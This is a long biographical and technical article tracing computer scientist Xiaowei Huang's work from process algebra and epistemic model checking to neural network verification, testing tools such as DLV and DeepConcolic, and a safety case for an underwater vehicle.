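# Xiaowei Huang: a career from formal methods to AI safety at Liverpool

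## Who is Xiaowei Huang, and what did he work on before neural networks?

Xiaowei Huang is Professor of Computer Science at the University of Liverpool, where he founded a laboratory for trustworthy autonomous systems. He previously worked at the University of Oxford and, before that, at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. His first papers date from a period in Beijing. He now tries to make AI systems "certifiably safe", as he puts it on his university home page, but for most of his first decade of publishing he wrote about concurrent programs and logics of knowledge rather than machine learning.

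### Verification, model checking and two kinds of logic

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, or finding a case where it does not. Testing is weaker because running a system on some inputs doesn't guarantee how it will behave on others.

Model checking is an automatic form of formal verification. The user supplies a model, which describes the states a system can be in and the steps between them, and a requirement written as a logical formula. The model checker then examines all the behaviours of the model and determines whether the formula holds. If it does not, the program can often return a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the requirement. Engineers use the method widely on computer hardware and network protocols. Large systems remain hard to check because every extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states.

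Temporal logic is a logic for statements about how a system changes over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Its operators include X (at the next moment), F (now or at some future moment) and G (now and at every future moment). Branching-time versions also have A (in all possible futures) and E (in some possible future). So AF p means that in every possible future, p is true now or at some later moment.

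Epistemic logic is a logic for statements about what each agent in a system knows, where an agent can be a program, a robot or a player in a game. An agent is defined to know p if p is true in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, regardless of how clever the agent is. The two logics can be used together to write requirements such as "the bank will eventually know that the payment has arrived, and the eavesdropper never will".

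### Beijing: when one component can replace another

Huang's publication record in dblp, a computer science bibliography, begins in 2007. He is listed there as *Xiaowei Huang 0001* to distinguish him from namesakes in Shenzhen and Wuhan. One 2007 paper, with Jie Meng, uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places to show how concurrent processes synchronise. Another, with Li Jiao and Weiming Lu, concerns non-interference, the security property that secret activity does not affect what outsiders can observe. His later papers with Jiao and Lu, ending with two journal articles in 2010, are about process algebras, small formal languages for building large concurrent systems from little processes with operators such as "run these in parallel" or "do one or the other".

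Most of that work was a search for congruence formats. Two processes can differ internally and still look the same to an observer, and theorists have proposed many definitions of this equivalence. For engineering, the equivalence should be a congruence, meaning that replacing any component of a larger program with an equivalent one gives an equivalent program. *A Precongruence Format For Should Testing Preorder* (2009), the manuscript of one of the two journal articles, cites weak bisimulation, which treats internal steps as invisible, as an equivalence that can fail this test. In the process language CCS, parallel composition preserves weak bisimulation but the choice operator does not. A congruence format removes the need to check every operator by hand in each new language. It is a condition on the shape of the rules that define a language's operators. If all the rules meet the condition,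 the equivalence is a congruence in that language, and it remains one when new operators are added whose rules also meet the condition.

The article deals with a preorder, a one-way version of equivalence, so the property in question is a "precongruence". The preorder is should testing, under which a process passes a test if success remains possible at every point along the way. This suits communication protocols because a message may get lost any finite number of times and the protocol still counts as delivering it. The article proves that a known format called τDes guarantees safe substitution for should testing. Earlier work had proposed τDes for an older testing relation, which requires every complete run to reach success. Each relation draws some distinctions that the other does not, so the new theorem did not follow from the old one.

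Neither dblp nor the University of Liverpool's *Xiaowei Huang* profile gives the institution, year, supervisor or subject of Huang's doctorate. dblp lists an undated affiliation with the Academy of Mathematics and Systems Science, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. The Institute of Software, also part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, keeps the published article by Huang, Jiao and Lu (2010) in its repository under the State Key Laboratory of Computer Science, but the record does not show which of the three worked there. By 2009 Huang was publishing from Sydney. A Beijing doctorate on process algebra would fit this evidence, but that is a guess. No source places the doctorate in epistemic logic, the subject he took up next.

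### Sydney: knowledge depends on memory

At the University of New South Wales, Huang worked with Ron van der Meyden, who had been publishing on knowledge in finite systems since the late 1990s. Most of their joint work is about which situations an agent cannot tell apart. The definition of knowledge leaves this open, and the answer depends on what the agent remembers.

Suppose a system with a light has two possible runs. In run A, the light is off at time 0, on at time 1 and off at time 2. In run B, it is always off. The actual run is A, and the time is now 2.

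- Under *perfect recall* the agent remembers everything it has seen: off, on, off. Run B could not have produced that sequence, so the agent knows that the light has been on.
- Under the *clock* semantics the agent has only the current time and the current observation: time 2, off. Run B looks exactly the same at time 2. The agent does not know that the light has been on.
- Under the *observational* semantics the agent has only "off". It cannot tell time 2 in run A from time 0, or from any moment of run B, so it does not even know the time.

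In *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, Huang and van der Meyden also treat a fourth case, asynchronous perfect recall, in which the agent remembers the order of its observations but notices time passing only when what it observes changes. In run B, such an agent would hold the single entry "off" forever and could not tell how long it had been waiting.

Richer memory gives agents more knowledge but makes model checking harder. Under the observational semantics, a computer can still solve the problem in time polynomial in the size of the input when knowledge is added to the standard branching-time logic CTL. With perfect recall and a full branching-time language, no algorithm solves every case.

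In *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*, the extended version of a 2010 ECAI conference paper, Huang and van der Meyden (2011) proved that model checking CTL with knowledge and clocks is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and the best known algorithms for the hardest of them take exponential time. Giving the agents a clock is therefore enough to make the problem hard. The difficulty is that, to work out what an agent knows at time 7, the model checker needs the set of all states that any run could be in at time 7. A model with n states has 2ⁿ possible sets, and a long run can pass through a great many of them before the pattern repeats.

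For the larger logic CTL\*, the proof of the upper bound adds one more agent, who sees the entire state of the system. "In all possible futures, p" then means the same as "the all-seeing agent knows p", because two runs that are in the same state at the same time have the same possible futures. The A and E operators can therefore be replaced with statements about what this agent knows, and the upper bound follows from an existing result for linear time by Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*.

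Model checking for CTL with clocks needs only logarithmic memory when the model stays fixed and the formula grows, but when the formula stays fixed and the model grows, it can be hard for any chosen level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP. This is a practical problem because real models are large and real formulas are short.

Restricting the temporal operators to EX ("possibly next") and EF ("possibly at some time") lowers the complexity to polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems. This fragment can still express the requirement that a bad state of knowledge never arises. The paper proves a slightly weaker lower bound and leaves the gap open. The lower-bound proof builds a model from cycles of different prime lengths, with one cycle for each place where a variable occurs in a set of logical formulas. Because the lengths share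 no factors, every combination of true and false occurs at some tick of the clock.

In the paper, Huang and van der Meyden also argued that an algorithm for clock semantics, published by Xiangyu Luo, Kaile Su, Qingliang Chen and others in 2005 and 2006, was wrong. Their counterexample has three states. State 1 loops to itself, while states 2 and 3 alternate. The agent cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and p is true only in state 2. If a run stays in state 1, the agent cannot rule out state 2 at time 0. At time 1 the alternative run has moved to state 3, which the agent can distinguish from state 1, so it knows that p is false. The older algorithm checks only that state 2 is possible at one of the times when the run is in state 1, rather than at all of them, so it reports a failure that does not exist.

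### What Huang added to MCK

These ideas were implemented in MCK, short for "model checking knowledge", a program first released in 2003. Van der Meyden and Peter Gammie published it in 2004, years before Huang's first paper with van der Meyden. Huang later extended the existing program and helped to document it.

The contribution easiest to credit to Huang is a debugging tool. When a formula fails, an ordinary temporal model checker can show the user one bad run. With branching time and knowledge, a single run may not explain the failure, because whether an agent knows something depends on other runs that the agent cannot rule out. In their first joint paper, *Model Checking Games for a Fair Branching-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2009), Huang and van der Meyden explained such failures through a game between the user and the program. The user starts by claiming that the formula holds,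 and each move narrows the dispute to a smaller piece of the formula at a particular state. If the user claims "agent 1 knows p", the program answers with a state that agent 1 cannot distinguish from the present one and in which p is false. The program must also be ready to show that the system can reach that state. They proved that the program has a winning strategy exactly when the formula fails. A user with a faulty specification therefore loses however they play, and can see from the moves where they misunderstood the system.

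To play well, the program needs its strategy in advance, so the pair also gave MCK an explicit-state model checker, which builds every reachable state one at a time and works only for small systems. MCK's main algorithms are symbolic. They store whole sets of states as ordered binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compressed graphs that represent yes-or-no functions, and operate on the sets directly. For example, to check what agents with clocks know at time d, MCK steps the set of possible states forward d times, then treats the resulting states as the only possible ones and applies the observational method, which takes little computation.

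Perfect recall requires more computation. For the simplest useful case, one agent's knowledge at a fixed time, the algorithm records which states are compatible with each possible sequence of observations. For a requirement that must hold at all times, it must list every set of states that the agent could ever consider possible. There can again be up to 2ⁿ of these sets, and Huang and van der Meyden expected the method to be impractical for models with many of them. Many of the main ideas were already in the 2003 release but had never been published. Huang and van der Meyden described the algorithms as implemented in MCK 0.5.0, released in November 2010, which also included perfect-recall algorithms that earlier releases lacked. They gave no performance figures and cited case studies that van der Meyden had written with other colleagues.

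### Chasing an evader

Huang published his own case studies in 2011 with a co-author from Defence R&D Canada, which helped fund the work. In *Model Checking Knowledge in Pursuit Evasion Games*, Huang, Maupin and van der Meyden used MCK to check strategies for catching someone who may be hiding.

Their warm-up example, which needs no epistemic logic, has two pursuers chasing an evader on a square grid that all three can see in full. MCK confirmed that capture is certain when the sides take turns and the pursuers close in as a pincer. When everyone moves at once and each pursuer may make any move towards the evader, MCK found an escape in which the evader steps back and forth in one column while the pursuers, on either side, keep stepping the opposite way. As the grids grew, the BDD method eventually reached the two-hour limit. Bounded model checking, which searches for counterexamples up to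 a chosen length, scaled well here, but it never terminates when no counterexample exists, so it could not confirm the turn-based result.

The more interesting game takes place on a map with blocked sight lines. A single pursuer sweeps a fixed route, gives chase on seeing the evader, and remembers where it last saw them. The evader may not be there, so the pursuer must eventually either catch the evader or know that the building is empty and stop searching. This requirement is written AF (caught ∨ K(absent)), where K stands for the pursuer's knowledge, and a purely temporal logic cannot express it. Requiring only that the evader is eventually caught or absent is too weak, because that holds in an empty building even if the pursuer searches forever.

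The experiments used three versions of the map. Version 1 has no loop. Version 2 adds one position that completes a loop, and version 3 lets the pursuer call an assistant who goes round the loop the other way. The times are for BDD-based checking on a desktop iMac with 4 GB of memory.

| Map | Requirement: the pursuer eventually ... | Holds? | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | catches the evader or knows they are absent | yes | 3.1 |
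| 1 | knows whether the evader is present | yes | 2.6 |
| 2 | catches the evader or knows they are absent | no | 3.6 |
| 2 | knows whether the evader is present | yes | 3.1 |
| 2 | catches the evader, knows they are absent, or knows they are present and can escape | yes | 2.4 |
| 3 | catches the evader or knows they are absent | yes | 16.6 |
| 3 | knows whether the evader is present | yes | 11.3 |

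Bounded model checking also found the endless chase on the second map, but took 367.9 seconds. Running time also depended on how a requirement was written. An equivalent and arguably clearer version of the "can escape" requirement took 66.1 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for the original.

The examples are small, with about twenty positions and one or two pursuers, and were presented as a test of feasibility. They also avoid the more computationally demanding kinds of memory. The pursuer has observational knowledge plus a few variables that the modeller chose by hand, such as the evader's last known position. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it means the case studies provide little evidence about how well perfect recall would scale.

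### From checking strategies to reasoning about them

In the 2011 games, people wrote the pursuer's strategy and MCK checked it. In *Synthesizing Strategies for Epistemic Goals by Epistemic Model Checking*, Huang and van der Meyden (2012) used a computer to find the strategy. Synthesis is generally much harder than checking, but they identified a special case in which it reduces to model checking, and used this reduction to generate strategies for deciding whether an evader is present.

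In 2014, Huang and van der Meyden's *A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge* extended temporal epistemic logic with "strategic" agents, so that the ordinary knowledge operator can express what someone could deduce from knowing other people's strategies. For example, a burglar who has read the guards' patrol plan learns more from seeing one guard than a burglar who has not. They applied the framework to examples from game theory and computer security, and showed that its model checking problem is decidable. Also in 2014, they posted *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, which dblp also lists as a 2018 article in *ACM Transactions on Computational Logic*.

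Huang also worked on this theme alone. *Bounded Model Checking of Strategy Ability with Perfect Recall* appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015, following his 2013 conference paper on bounded planning with perfect recall. "Strategy ability" means whether agents have a strategy that achieves a given goal. Perfect recall easily makes problems undecidable, so limiting the length of the search is a natural compromise.

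Huang's affiliation with Jinan University, in Guangzhou, is the only one whose dates are unclear. dblp lists it without years, and Huang does not mention it in the career summary on his home page. dblp does list five conference papers he published between 2015 and 2017 with Qingliang Chen and Kaile Su, two of the researchers whose algorithm he had faulted in 2010. Their topics include how communication lets agents achieve more and how norms should change as a multi-agent system runs.

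Huang was also adding probabilities to the logic of knowledge, starting with a 2011 paper with Cheng Luo and van der Meyden. In such a logic, an agent can assign probabilities to things it cannot observe. A 2016 paper on the complexity of model checking probabilistic knowledge was his first with Marta Kwiatkowska, with whom he later began working on neural networks.

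## How did he come to verify neural networks at Oxford?

By 2016 Huang was working with Marta Kwiatkowska, an Oxford professor known for probabilistic model checking, in which the model includes the probability of each step. Neither dblp nor his University of Liverpool page gives his job title or start date at Oxford. His first paper with Kwiatkowska appeared at the AAAI conference in early 2016, so they were probably working together by late 2015. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which they wrote with Sen Wang and Min Wu, gives his address as Oxford, as does the version revised for a 2017 conference. By October 2017 he had moved to Liverpool, which is his address on *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Matthew Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska.

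The 2016 paper acknowledges the Mobile Autonomy grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder. Kwiatkowska wrote in *Are we safe in self-driving cars?*, a magazine article from winter 2017, that the five-year grant began in 2015 and supported her work on verifying neural networks. It may have funded Huang's research post, although the acknowledgement doesn't show who paid his salary. The grant may also explain his change of subject, since self-driving cars increasingly relied on neural networks to see.

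### Trust between people and machines

His first work at Oxford continued his research from Sydney. The 2016 AAAI paper, *Model Checking Probabilistic Knowledge: A PSPACE Case*, concerns a version of the model-checking problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. A year later, he and Kwiatkowska published a logic for reasoning about trust. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik published the full version, *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, in 2019.

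In Huang's earlier work, an agent's knowledge depended on what it had observed. In the trust logic, PRTL\*, agents also have goals and intentions, and each assigns probabilities to what the others want. Trust is then a kind of belief. Agent A can believe that B is able to do a task (competence), that B is willing to do it (disposition), or that A needs B or would do better by relying on B (dependence). The logic combines these beliefs with time and probability, so it can express, for example, that a passenger's trust in a car to complete the journey will eventually reach at least 90%.

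Huang and colleagues illustrate the logic with a game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the 15 dollars into 40, then either shares it equally or keeps it all. Standard game theory predicts that a selfish Bob will keep the money, so Alice will not invest, but experiments with people have not confirmed this. In PRTL\*, Alice can have a degree of belief that Bob is the sharing type and revise it as she watches him.

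This flexibility means that no algorithm can check the logic in every case, because trust depends on everything that has happened so far and the model branches without end. Huang and colleagues identified restricted versions that an algorithm can always check, some of them efficiently.

One motivation was a fatal Tesla crash on Autopilot, which they attributed to the driver trusting the car too much. But how much a driver should trust a car also depends on how reliable its software is, and there was no good way to check this for large neural networks. In his slides for *Verification of Deep Learning Systems* (2017), Huang treated trust and neural networks as two lines of work on the same problem, the verification of robots and autonomous systems.

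### Adversarial examples

A neural network is a program whose many numerical parameters are set by training on data rather than by hand. Each layer of the network turns a list of numbers, called activations, into another list. In an image classifier, the last list determines the answer.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. Kwiatkowska's article shows a photograph of a red traffic light in Oxford that a well-known object detector recognises correctly. Turning 11 pixels white makes the detector classify the light as an oven. It makes the same kind of mistake when the altered picture is printed and photographed from several angles.

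By 2016 researchers had several programs for finding adversarial examples, most of which used the network's gradients to determine which pixels to change. These programs could show that a network was fragile, but when one found nothing, an adversarial example might still exist. Huang and Kwiatkowska wanted a method that could prove none existed.

### What counts as a safe decision

Formal verification needs a requirement, and nobody can write a formula for "looks like a stop sign". Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by checking one decision at a time. The user picks an image and a region around it, small enough that a human would assign every image in it to the same class. The network's decision is safe if the network also assigns all of those images to the same class.

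Because the region may contain infinitely many points, the user also chooses a set of manipulations to make the search finite. These manipulations, such as raising or lowering certain values by a fixed amount, represent scratches, poor camera angles or changes in the light. The program starts from the original image and applies one manipulation after another until the resulting image is outside the region. Huang and colleagues call each sequence a ladder. The ladders form a tree, and the program checks the network's output at every rung.

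If the whole region is safe, every rung is safe. The converse can fail, because the network's answer might change and change back between two rungs. Huang and colleagues proved that the converse holds when every manipulation is *minimal*, meaning that it cannot be split into two smaller ones with a point between them whose class differs from the classes at both ends.

Digital images have a smallest possible step, because each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Searching in unit steps is exact but usually impractical. If ten pixels of a greyscale image can each vary by up to 10 levels in either direction, there are 21¹⁰ images to check, or about 17 trillion.

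### From layer to layer

The program, called DLV (Deep Learning Verification), therefore starts with coarse steps and refines them as it moves deeper into the network. At each new layer, it chooses a region that covers the previous one and a set of steps fine enough that a sequence of them can reproduce each step in the previous layer. If it finds no change of class, it continues to the next layer. If it finds one, it looks for an input that would produce those activations and discards the change if no such input exists.

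In a toy example, a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each classifies points as above or below a curve. Huang and colleagues took the point (3.59, 1.11) and let each coordinate vary by 1. DLV first checked that point and eight points around it. The network gave all nine the same class, even though the region contained points of the other class. DLV then moved to the first hidden layer, chose two of the 20 neurons, and searched again with steps that were finer when mapped back to the input. This search found a point that the network put in the other class.

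An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be satisfied. DLV uses one called Z3 to choose the regions and step sizes for each new layer, to search within a layer, and to turn activations back into an image. DLV finds the class of a point by running the network and never gives Z3 the whole network as one formula, which is a large part of why it could be used on large networks.

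DLV still needed shortcuts. It varies only a limited number of activations, those furthest from the layer's average. It divides these into small groups, called features, and assumes that the groups are independent so that it can search them separately. Exact refinement between layers also led to impractically small steps, so DLV accepts an approximate match.

### What DLV found

Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The table shows the four image classifiers they tested. The parameter count for the traffic-sign network comes from Huang's 2017 slides.

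| Images | Parameters | Activations DLV could change | Time to find a failure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 600,810 | up to 150, first layer | up to several minutes | a 7 becomes a 3 (in a separate test on pixels) |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,250,858 | up to 500, first layer | seconds to 20 minutes | a car becomes a frog |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 571,723 | up to 1,000, first layer | seconds to about 20 minutes | a stop sign becomes a speed limit of 30 |
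| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 138,357,544 | up to 20,000, second layer | not reported | a street sign becomes a birdhouse |

DLV needed only seconds to alter an image of an 80 speed limit sign so that the network classified it as a 30 sign with 99% confidence. The tool also reported some decisions as safe. It checked every layer of the digit network and found no errors when up to 40 activations could change. It also found none for a second street sign when 20,000 activations in the ImageNet network's second layer could change.

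DLV found adversarial examples with smaller changes to the image than one existing method, FGSM, but larger changes than another, JSMA. On 500 digits, DLV's faster search, which tries features in a single order, found adversarial examples for 98% of the images, at an average distance of 0.27 from the original. FGSM found them for 97.2%, at 0.32, and JSMA for 99%, at 0.11. The reason to use DLV was that it could also draw a conclusion when it found no adversarial example.

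### What the guarantee covers

If an adversarial example exists in the region being searched, an exhaustive search is guaranteed to find it, provided that the manipulations are minimal. This guarantee applies only to one network, one image, one region and one set of manipulations.

Minimality is a large assumption. Huang and colleagues said that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, and that checking whether a given set is minimal is generally intractable for a network of realistic size. Refinement makes the steps smaller, and for digital images it must eventually reach the unit step, but the practical runs used approximate refinement and relied on independent features. The "safe" verdicts on large networks are therefore conditional on these assumptions, and much weaker than a proof about every small change to the picture. The failures don't depend on them, since anyone can confirm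 a wrong answer by running the network on the altered image.

The cost of the search also grows exponentially with the number of features, and Huang and colleagues called it prohibitive for larger images.

### Was it one of the first?

On his University of Liverpool page, Huang describes DLV as "one of the first SMT-based DNN verifiers" (DNN stands for deep neural network). An earlier neural network verifier appeared in 2010. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella replaced a network with a simpler approximation made of linear constraints, such that if the approximation was safe, so was the network. Huang and colleagues cited this work but noted that it handled only six neurons, three of them hidden.

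Reluplex is the closer comparison, and it appeared at the same 2017 conference, Computer Aided Verification (CAV). Huang and his co-authors posted the first version of their paper in October 2016, about four months before Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) posted *Reluplex*. Reluplex is itself an SMT solver, built for networks that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU has two cases, so a network with n of them can have 2ⁿ combinations. Reluplex starts by allowing some ReLUs to have inconsistent inputs and outputs, repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only when it has to.

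Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. The proof covers a whole range of situations and makes no assumption about minimal steps. DLV could handle much larger networks and other kinds of layer, but it checked one image at a time and its guarantee was weaker. Huang and colleagues doubted that Reluplex would scale, since their digit classifier alone would have 630,016 ReLUs.

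"One of the first" is a fair description of DLV for deep networks. "SMT-based" fits Reluplex better, because the solver decides the whole question in Reluplex but assists a search in DLV.

### A game and a sawtooth

Wicker, a student at the University of Georgia, came to Oxford for a summer internship and worked on a method that needs no access to the network's internals. Wicker and colleagues treated the search for an adversarial example as a game in which one player picks a visually prominent part of the image and the other picks which pixels to change there. They tested the method on the network that won a public competition to recognise traffic lights. They could get all 500 test images that the network did not already classify as green misclassified as green by changing an average of 3.23 of the 37,632 input values.

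They also found that Lipschitz continuity could replace the minimality assumption. A network is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes at most K times as fast as its input, for some constant K. If K is known, one can calculate how fine a grid of test images must be to avoid missing a change of class between grid points. But searching the whole grid was still far from feasible for ordinary photographs.

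*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) used K differently, to find the highest and lowest values that an output can take over a region. If only one input varies and the output is 0.9 at some point, the output cannot be below 0.9 − Kd at distance d from that point. Drawing this limit around every point tested so far gives a sawtooth line below the true curve. The algorithm next tests the input where the line is lowest, which raises the line there, and stops when the gap between the line's lowest point and the lowest output found is small enough. To handle several inputs, it nests one such search inside another.

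On a network with six layers and 250 neurons, their program took 15.1 seconds, while the rival SHERLOCK took almost ten minutes and Reluplex did not finish within the time limit. That network suits the method because it has only two inputs, and the method's difficulty depends on the number of inputs that vary, not the number of neurons. In their tests on images, Ruan and colleagues let eight pixels vary at a time.

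### What carried over from model checking

DLV takes its basic plan from model checking, which is to make the possibilities finite, search them all, and return a counterexample if there is one. Its main difficulty also comes from model checking, since each extra pixel multiplies the number of cases much as each extra variable does in a model of a protocol. Games had also been part of Huang's work since his first paper in Sydney. The definition of safety resembles the definition of knowledge, but uses images that a human would not distinguish instead of situations that an agent cannot tell apart. Huang and colleagues do not mention the resemblance, so it may be a coincidence.

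The logic did not carry over to DLV. Users of MCK, the model checker from Sydney, could write formulas about time and knowledge, while DLV checks a single built-in requirement, that the class stays the same. Ordinary model checking also starts from a given finite model, but DLV has to construct one from a continuous space, which is why it needs the minimality assumption.

DLV also had no equivalent of the compressed graphs that MCK uses to handle huge sets of states at once. In 2017 Kwiatkowska still hoped that such symbolic methods would help with large images. Other researchers later followed whole sets of inputs through a network approximately, which is faster but sometimes fails to prove that a safe network is safe. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) describes verification tools as significantly advanced but still typically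 limited to answering "safe" or "unsafe". According to Huang's own page in 2026, exact verification does not scale to production networks.

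## What has he built at Liverpool, and with whom?

Huang began teaching at Liverpool in the second semester of 2017/18, with a second-year course on designing computer games. Since 2018 he has taught advanced artificial intelligence to second-year students. He had the title of Professor by November 2022, according to the news page of his laboratory, the Trustworthy ACPS Lab. His university profile lists his post as a personal chair, a professorship that a university awards to a particular person. Neither of these pages nor his home page gives the year he received the chair or the ranks he held before it.

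### The laboratory

The lab's full name is the Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (TACPS) Laboratory. Cyber-physical systems are software-controlled machines, such as cars and robots. According to Huang's University of Liverpool home page, the lab aims for every AI system used in a safety-critical setting to come with a certification guarantee. The page gives no founding date, but the earliest researchers it lists joined in 2018. The lab moved into the university's new Digital Innovation Facility in May 2022. In 2026 the page listed two current postdocs and nine PhD students who had not yet finished.

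More than ten others have left. Most of those below now work at other British universities.

| Researcher | Time with Huang | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Youcheng Sun | postdoc, 2018–2019 | Manchester |
| Xingyu Zhao | postdoc, 2021 | Warwick |
| Yi Dong | postdoc, 2021–2023 | Southampton |
| Ronghui Mu | postdoc, 2023–2024 | Exeter |
| Gaojie Jin | PhD, 2019–2023 | Exeter |
| Wei Huang | PhD, 2019–2023 | Purple Mountain Laboratories |

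Sun, Wenjie Ruan and Daniel Kroening, three of Huang's main collaborators, were at Oxford when they began writing with him about neural networks. Ruan later moved to Exeter, where he directs his own lab on trustworthy AI. Zhao first published with Huang in 2019, two years before joining the Liverpool lab. Their paper was about checking whether autonomous robots have enough battery for their missions.

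Judging by their joint papers and PhD students, Sven Schewe is his closest senior colleague at Liverpool. Outside Liverpool, he has worked with Lijun Zhang on tools for verifying neural networks and on training networks that are easier to verify, and with Saddek Bensalem on monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs while an object detector is running. dblp lists papers with both from 2024 and 2025.

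### DeepConcolic: how much of a network has a test exercised?

Testing is faster than the exhaustive search of DLV, Huang's Oxford verifier, but it does not provide a proof, and engineers still need to know when they have tested enough. For ordinary software they measure coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that at least one test has run.

This measure is not very informative for a neural network, because almost any input runs almost every line of its code. The exception is the ReLU, which handles positive and negative values differently. In the slides *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Huang writes the ReLU as an "if" statement and treats a positive value, which activates the neuron, as running the line inside it. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Other researchers introduced it in 2017 with a tool called DeepXplore. Huang objected that 100%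 coverage is too easy to reach.

He therefore worked with Sun and Kroening to adapt MC/DC, a stricter criterion that engineers use for the most critical aircraft software. Suppose a program's decision is true when c is not 4 and either a > 3 or b = 0. One test in which all three conditions are true and another in which all are false would cover every value of every condition, but they would not show that c affects the decision. MC/DC requires a pair of tests in which only the condition on c changes and the decision changes too, and similar pairs for a and b. In the version for networks, the decision is whether a neuron is active, and the conditions are whether the neurons in the layer before are active. Between the two test inputs, that neuron and exactly one neuron in the earlier layer must switch between active and inactive.

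The remaining problem is to find inputs that meet such requirements. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, used a method that alternates between *conc*rete runs of a program and symb*olic* analysis of it. Their tool, DeepConcolic, works as follows when the goal is neuron coverage:

1. Run the network on one image and record which neurons are active.
2. Among the neurons that no test has activated, choose the one that came closest. A neuron that reached −1 is a better target than one that reached −100, after an adjustment for the typical size of values in each layer.
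3. Take the image that came closest and write constraints for a new one. The target neuron must become active, and all neurons in earlier layers must stay on or off as before.
4. Solve the constraints for the image nearest to the original, and add it to the tests if it is close enough to an image whose correct class is known.
5. Repeat until every neuron is covered or the remaining ones have used up their computing budget. Then look for adversarial examples by comparing the network's answer on each test image with its answer on the nearest known one.

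Step 3 makes the problem solvable. Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the network is a linear function, and a standard linear programming solver can handle it. Each on-off pattern corresponds to one path through an ordinary program. Checking every pattern would amount to formal verification, but there are far too many, so DeepConcolic uses the concrete runs to choose a few to solve.

Starting from a single image, DeepConcolic covered more neurons than DeepXplore on both of the datasets that Sun and colleagues tried:

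| Tool | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, limiting the change to each pixel | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, limiting the number of changed pixels | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, range over three settings | 80.77–82.68% | 77.56–83.25% |

DeepXplore was much faster, finishing in seconds, while DeepConcolic's experiments had a 12-hour limit. DeepConcolic also found adversarial examples that differed from a known image by a single pixel or by a single step in brightness.

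It is less clear that coverage is the right thing to maximise. With a limit on how much each pixel could change, 13.93% of the digit tests generated for neuron coverage were adversarial, compared with 0.02% for the stricter MC/DC-style criterion. Testing with the stricter criterion did not reveal more failures here, although the two runs are not strictly comparable, since the second started from 1,000 images and targeted only some of the neurons. The results also depended heavily on how the distance between images was measured. With a limit instead on how many pixels could change, the adversarial share for neuron coverage fell to 0.53% on digits but rose from 0.79% to 5.59% on photographs.

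Some of Huang's Oxford methods relied on the Lipschitz constant K, the limit on how fast a network's output can change. In a further experiment, a million random pairs of nearby inputs for one digit never showed a rate of change above 3.23, but DeepConcolic found pairs that reached 10.38. An estimate of K from the random pairs would have been less than a third of the true value, and a verifier that used it could have missed adversarial examples.

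DeepXplore came out a year before this line of work and served as its baseline, although Huang's home page describes the two as parallel. The concolic method itself was new. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, calls its inventors pioneers but considers the approach limited, because activated neurons are a shallow description of what a network does. In *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020), Huang, Sun and others applied DeepConcolic to a system that follows vehicles in aerial video, and wrote that such tests raise confidence but provide no guarantee.

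### SOLITUDE: a safety case for an underwater vehicle

The UK Ministry of Defence had helped to fund DeepConcolic. In October 2020 Huang started SOLITUDE ("Safety Argument for Learning-enabled Autonomous Underwater Vehicles"), a project with the ministry's research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). It aimed to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators already require safety cases for nuclear power.

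*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account. The Huang named in the citation is Wei Huang, the PhD student, who is second author. Xiaowei Huang is the last author. The vehicle has to follow a route, recognise and inspect objects such as pipelines, keep a safe distance from them and dock by itself. It recognises the objects with a neural network called YOLOv3.

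The argument starts from the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Because "acceptably safe" is vague, Dong and colleagues replace this with the claim that the vehicle meets a list of safety requirements. They then need a supporting argument that the list is complete and correct. Engineers find the requirements using a hazard analysis borrowed from the chemical industry, in which they ask what would happen if each flow of data in the vehicle were late, wrong or missing. For instance, if the network passes the wrong object to the obstacle-avoidance software, the vehicle may steer erratically and hit a pipeline. One remedy is to keep the maximum safe distance whenever the network's output is uncertain.

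Engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of component failures would lead to an accident, such as the loss of a safe distance. If they know what probability of that accident is tolerable, they can work backwards to how often the network may misclassify an object. Finally, they have to show that the network misclassifies objects no more often than that.

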